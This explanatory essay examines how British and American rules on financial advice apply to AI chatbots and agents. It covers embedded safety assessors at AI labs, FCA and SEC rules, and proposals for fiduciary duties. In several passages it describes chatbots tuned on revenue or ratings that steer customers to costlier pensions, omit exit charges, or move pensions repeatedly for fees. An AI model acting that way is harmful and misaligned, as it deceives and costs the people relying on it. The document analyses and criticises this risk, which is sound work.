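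OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

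Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. American bank examiners, some of whom work full-time at the largest banks, have a legal right of access. They can demand documents, and their agencies can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

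METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners mostly keep theirs confidential. Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened. A bank could make a similar argument for redacting its reward signal and conversion figures, the evidence a mis-selling inspector would most need. A regulator's inspector could at least use them in confidence.

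Examiners may not use the legal powers they have. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, had examiners inside Wells Fargo while staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested. The agency's own *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found that the agency knew in 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's incentive schemes and failed to follow them up properly.

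## Do today's rules cover AI advisers?

The examiners inside Wells Fargo had undisputed powers that they failed to use. But with an AI adviser, both the regulator's powers and the customer's chance of compensation depend on who owns the system and what it does.

Suppose a customer has £50,000 in a former employer's pension that charges 0.3% a year. They ask an AI system whether to move it, and it tells them to switch to a pension that holds much the same funds but charges 0.9%. Following the advice would cost them about £300 in the first year. They might have asked their bank's chatbot, a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, or an AI agent that can make the transfer itself.

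### Asking the bank's chatbot

British firms need the FCA's authorisation for certain activities, which normally include recommending that someone move a pension. The regulatory perimeter separates these activities from those that anyone may carry out. Mills explains that the perimeter depends on what a firm does, so it applies equally to a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist".

If the bank's chatbot recommended the switch, the bank is liable, even if another company built the model. The customer can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman, who doesn't have to establish why the chatbot gave bad advice.

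The rule that made steelworkers take regulated advice before transferring their pensions covers only benefits the customer has already earned. A nurse can still leave the health service scheme and pay into a personal pension without consulting anyone, and would end up in much the same position as Amanda Pollock.

The bank must also follow the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023 and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, summarises the duty as requiring firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The duty also covers price, and a lender that kept 62p of every pound customers paid for PPI would have struggled to show that the policy was fair value.

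However, the Consumer Duty is not a fiduciary duty. A bank can still choose to sell only its own pensions, and it doesn't have to tell customers that a competitor charges less. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, though the ombudsman can take it into account.

If a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can personally fine the senior manager responsible for that part of the business for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This partly answers Quentin Davies's complaint that those who ran the pension sales got away "scot free". No firm told Mills that this system should change, but he expects responsibility to become harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on outside developers. A manager whose team kept whichever chatbot version sold best might not know that it had stopped mentioning exit charges. The FCA would then have to decide whether a reasonable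 manager would have checked.

### Guidance, advice and targeted support

The bank's chatbot might never recommend the switch. It could describe the bank's pension at length, mention the old one briefly and leave the customer to decide. If this counts as guidance, the bank doesn't have to check that the pension suits the customer. The Consumer Duty still applies, but the FCA would have to show that the chatbot's wording caused foreseeable harm, which is harder than finding an unsuitable recommendation in a file.

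Since April 2026, firms with the right permission have also been able to offer targeted support, which falls between guidance and full advice. A firm suggests a course of action to a group of customers with shared characteristics, such as people in their fifties who are saving too little for retirement. It doesn't have to assess each person's full circumstances.

Targeted support suits a simple questionnaire better than a chat model. If a customer mentions a serious illness halfway through the conversation, a chatbot that ignores it may give a poor answer, while one that takes it into account may be giving personal advice without the bank noticing. But targeted support also helps supervisors, because a firm has to work out its suggestions for each group in advance and an inspector can read them, much like the rules of a robo-adviser.

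### Asking ChatGPT

Because general-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's remit, a customer who loses £300 a year by following ChatGPT's advice can't take the complaint to the ombudsman or the industry's compensation scheme. They could sue OpenAI, but would probably face terms of service that warn against relying on the answers, and legal costs far above £300. The provider of the new pension gave no advice, so it is unlikely to owe the customer anything for the bad recommendation.

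Many people don't realise that they have no formal route to recourse after taking investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% of respondents to the Mills Review survey correctly said so, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

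Mills found that about 26% of consumers trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. In its summary of a separate plan for AI in finance, Financial Institutions News (2026) misreported this as 26% using them for such advice, but only 16% used any AI tool for financial matters. The 16% figure is a better guide to how many people such advice could already have harmed.

Mills was also concerned about how these assistants might earn money. Referral fees, paid placement and similar arrangements could create services that work much like regulated advice before regulators catch up. Whoever controls the assistant could influence which products it shows customers and how it ranks those products.

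General consumer law covers some biased advice. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for misleading customers, and secretly taking payment from a pension provider for a recommendation would probably count as misleading. But a chatbot can also learn to recommend expensive pensions because users rate confident answers highly. In that case, no one has paid for the recommendation, and the company may not know about the bias.

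### What the FCA has done since July

Mills recommended that the FCA review how people use general-purpose assistants for pensions, savings, mortgages and debt, and whether the perimeter still makes sense. Lawyers would examine when a conversation becomes advice and whether an assistant that answers all kinds of questions is giving financial advice "by way of business", one of the legal tests for regulation. He wanted the review finished within three to six months of his report, by 6 January 2027 at the latest.

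This was only a recommendation to the FCA, which does not appear to have published such a review by early December 2026. In October its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into current work. She also asked the companies behind general-purpose AI tools for clear disclaimers on financial information and advice, but the FCA set no deadline. Disclaimers could correct the belief that someone regulates the answers. They are less likely to stop people following biased advice, since the labels and warnings in the book experiment had little effect.

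The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on the day of Rusu's speech, gives examples of good and poor practice in testing outcomes for different groups of customers, assigning responsibility and preparing for disruption. It introduces no new requirements. Testing by group could help to find a chatbot that misleads only a few customers, provided the firm chooses the right groups.

Mills also recommended that the FCA ask the government for wider powers, including direct power to enforce consumer law against digital companies. But Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation on AI. The FCA has said it will rely on existing frameworks, which it believes already deal with many of the risks. That argument is reasonable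 for a bank's chatbot but weaker for ChatGPT, because most of those frameworks don't apply to it.

### Letting an agent make the transfer

On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Companies whose agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions must work out which of these activities need authorisation. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling the business a technology provider does not exempt it. The FCA expects some agents to need authorisation from launch and others later, as their abilities grow.

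The same company could therefore be outside the regulatory perimeter when its assistant tells the customer to move the pension, but inside it when its agent makes the transfer. The advice causes the £300 loss in both cases. The company could stay outside the perimeter by having the assistant stop just before the transfer and tell the customer which button to press.

With an agent, at least three firms are involved: the company that runs it, the old pension provider and the new one. If the company running the agent needed authorisation and did not have it, the FCA could take action against it, but the customer might still be unable to use the ombudsman. The old provider would have to explain why it accepted the agent's instruction. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.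 The old provider might check all of this and find that the customer had told the agent to "find me the best pension", which would prove that the agent had permission to act but not that it chose well.

Mills notes that consenting once may not be enough when an agent keeps acting on its own. An agent that moved a customer's pension every year could repeat the harm of the annuity replacements at MetLife, especially if the agent's owner earned a fee for each move.

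### Asking an American broker's chatbot

The closest American equivalent is the decision to move money from a workplace 401(k) into an individual retirement account. If a broker's chatbot recommends the move, Regulation Best Interest applies. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on the circumstances, including how closely it is tailored to the individual and whether it reads as a call to action. As in Britain, a chatbot could avoid a clear recommendation while making one choice sound much better.

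The rule's provisions on conflicts of interest are also written for human sellers. Brokers must reduce conflicts that give a "natural person" at the firm an incentive to put the firm's interest or their own ahead of the customer's. This covers a salesman on commission, and perhaps a manager whose bonus depends on the chatbot's sales. A chatbot is not a natural person, so a reward signal based on sales doesn't fit this provision. Brokers can disclose most firm-level conflicts instead of removing them, although their general duty to the customer remains.

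In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have dealt with this more directly. It covered technology that brokers and investment advisers used to predict or guide investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to test the technology for conflicts of interest before using it and periodically afterwards. If it put the firm's interest ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate or neutralise that effect rather than just disclose it.

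In the earlier example of products A and B, training favoured the worse product once the weight on the firm's revenue passed 0.4. Removing revenue from the score would eliminate the conflict. A firm that kept the weight at 0.3 might argue that it had neutralised the conflict, but it would have to show this for every pair of products it sold.

Critics of the SEC's proposal objected that its definition of technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets. They also thought firms might give up useful tools rather than check each one for conflicts of interest. A rule limited to systems that talk to customers could have met the first objection. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

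Investment advisers already owe a fiduciary duty when they use software, but the law often lets them keep a conflict of interest if they disclose it fully and the client consents. The withdrawal left that gap in place. For example, the SEC's case over Schwab's robo-adviser would have been harder to bring if Schwab had plainly told clients that it set the amount of cash in their portfolios partly to earn more for its bank.

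It is less clear who would be liable for a general-purpose assistant's answer. A company that charges for personalised advice about securities may have to register as an investment adviser, while publishers of impersonal advice are exempt. An assistant that has seen the customer's accounts is hard to compare with such a publisher, but one that gives everyone the same explanation of 401(k) rules is closer.

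The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, could act if an assistant disguised an advert as impartial advice. The ban covers technology companies, even those without a financial licence. But the FTC has no authority over banks, which answer to other regulators, and customers can't sue under the ban themselves. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also removed the FTC's quickest way to win refunds, so the agency can more easily stop a deceptive chatbot than compensate the people it misled.

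The old scandals could still recur in several ways.

| Old scandal | Where today's rules are strongest | How an AI adviser could repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| British personal pensions | A regulated firm recommends leaving a better scheme | A general-purpose assistant gives the same advice, or a bank's "guidance" barely mentions the scheme |
| PPI | A British lender sells a policy that is poor value | An American lender's chatbot sells loan insurance, which is not an investment and so falls outside the SEC's rules |
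| American annuities | A broker recommends a variable annuity because it pays more | A chatbot promotes a fixed annuity under state rules that don't count commission as a material conflict |

### Should an AI adviser owe its user loyalty?

One proposal is to impose a fiduciary duty on the companies that run AI advisers and agents. The law usually requires a human agent with power over someone's money to be loyal to that person, because the customer depends on the agent's knowledge and can't watch every decision. The same is true of software that moves a pension, so it would be odd if replacing the human removed the protection. The duty would have to fall on the company that runs the software, because software can't pay compensation.

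In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin made a related argument about online companies, comparing them with doctors and lawyers, who also know a great deal about people who depend on them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, who may profit when the company acts against its users. This objection is strongest for companies whose main business is selling influence over users, and weaker for a bank that could charge openly for advice. Investment advisory firms with shareholders already owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

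Cost is a more practical objection. Bhattacharya and colleagues found 16% fewer brokerage firms in counties where brokers owed a fiduciary duty, but no clear fall in annuity sales. A small firm with a specialised pension chatbot could not spread its legal costs over millions of users, as a large AI company could.

Companies might also stop their assistants from answering questions about pensions. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, so many people would lose help they could not replace. He recommends a public-interest AI service for financial guidance, which might fill some of the gap if the government or another body paid for it.

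Much of this risk comes from combining a duty of care, which makes the adviser responsible for careless mistakes, with a duty of loyalty, which forbids it to favour its own interests. A law could require general-purpose assistants to be loyal without making their owners pay for every honest error about pension tax. OpenAI would then have a reason to keep pension companies' money from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but less reason to make ChatGPT refuse pension questions.

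### Steering without a recommendation

Even a strong duty would leave a gap if it applied only when the AI made a recommendation. A chatbot can steer people without telling them to switch, by making the alternatives sound unappealing, as in the book experiment. Filabi and co-authors have proposed regulating steering that falls short of a recommendation.

The obvious objection to a rule against influencing customers is that it would be too vague. Any answer has to mention one pension first, and even an honest explanation may influence the choice, so an AI adviser could not follow a rule against all influence.

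Under a narrower definition based on the paired test, a regulator could treat an answer as steering if customers become more likely to choose a product when it earns the firm more, while everything that matters to them stays the same. The regulator wouldn't have to judge whether the wording was too enthusiastic. Routine tests could use simulated customers, but the regulator would need to check that they responded similarly to real ones.

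Such a rule would still need a threshold. At £1 a conversation, the earlier paired test would cost about £2,200 for one pair of products, or £220,000 for 100 pairs. A large bank could easily afford this, but a small advice firm might need its chatbot's supplier to run the tests. The regulator would still need access to the firm's training records to look for biases the test can't detect.
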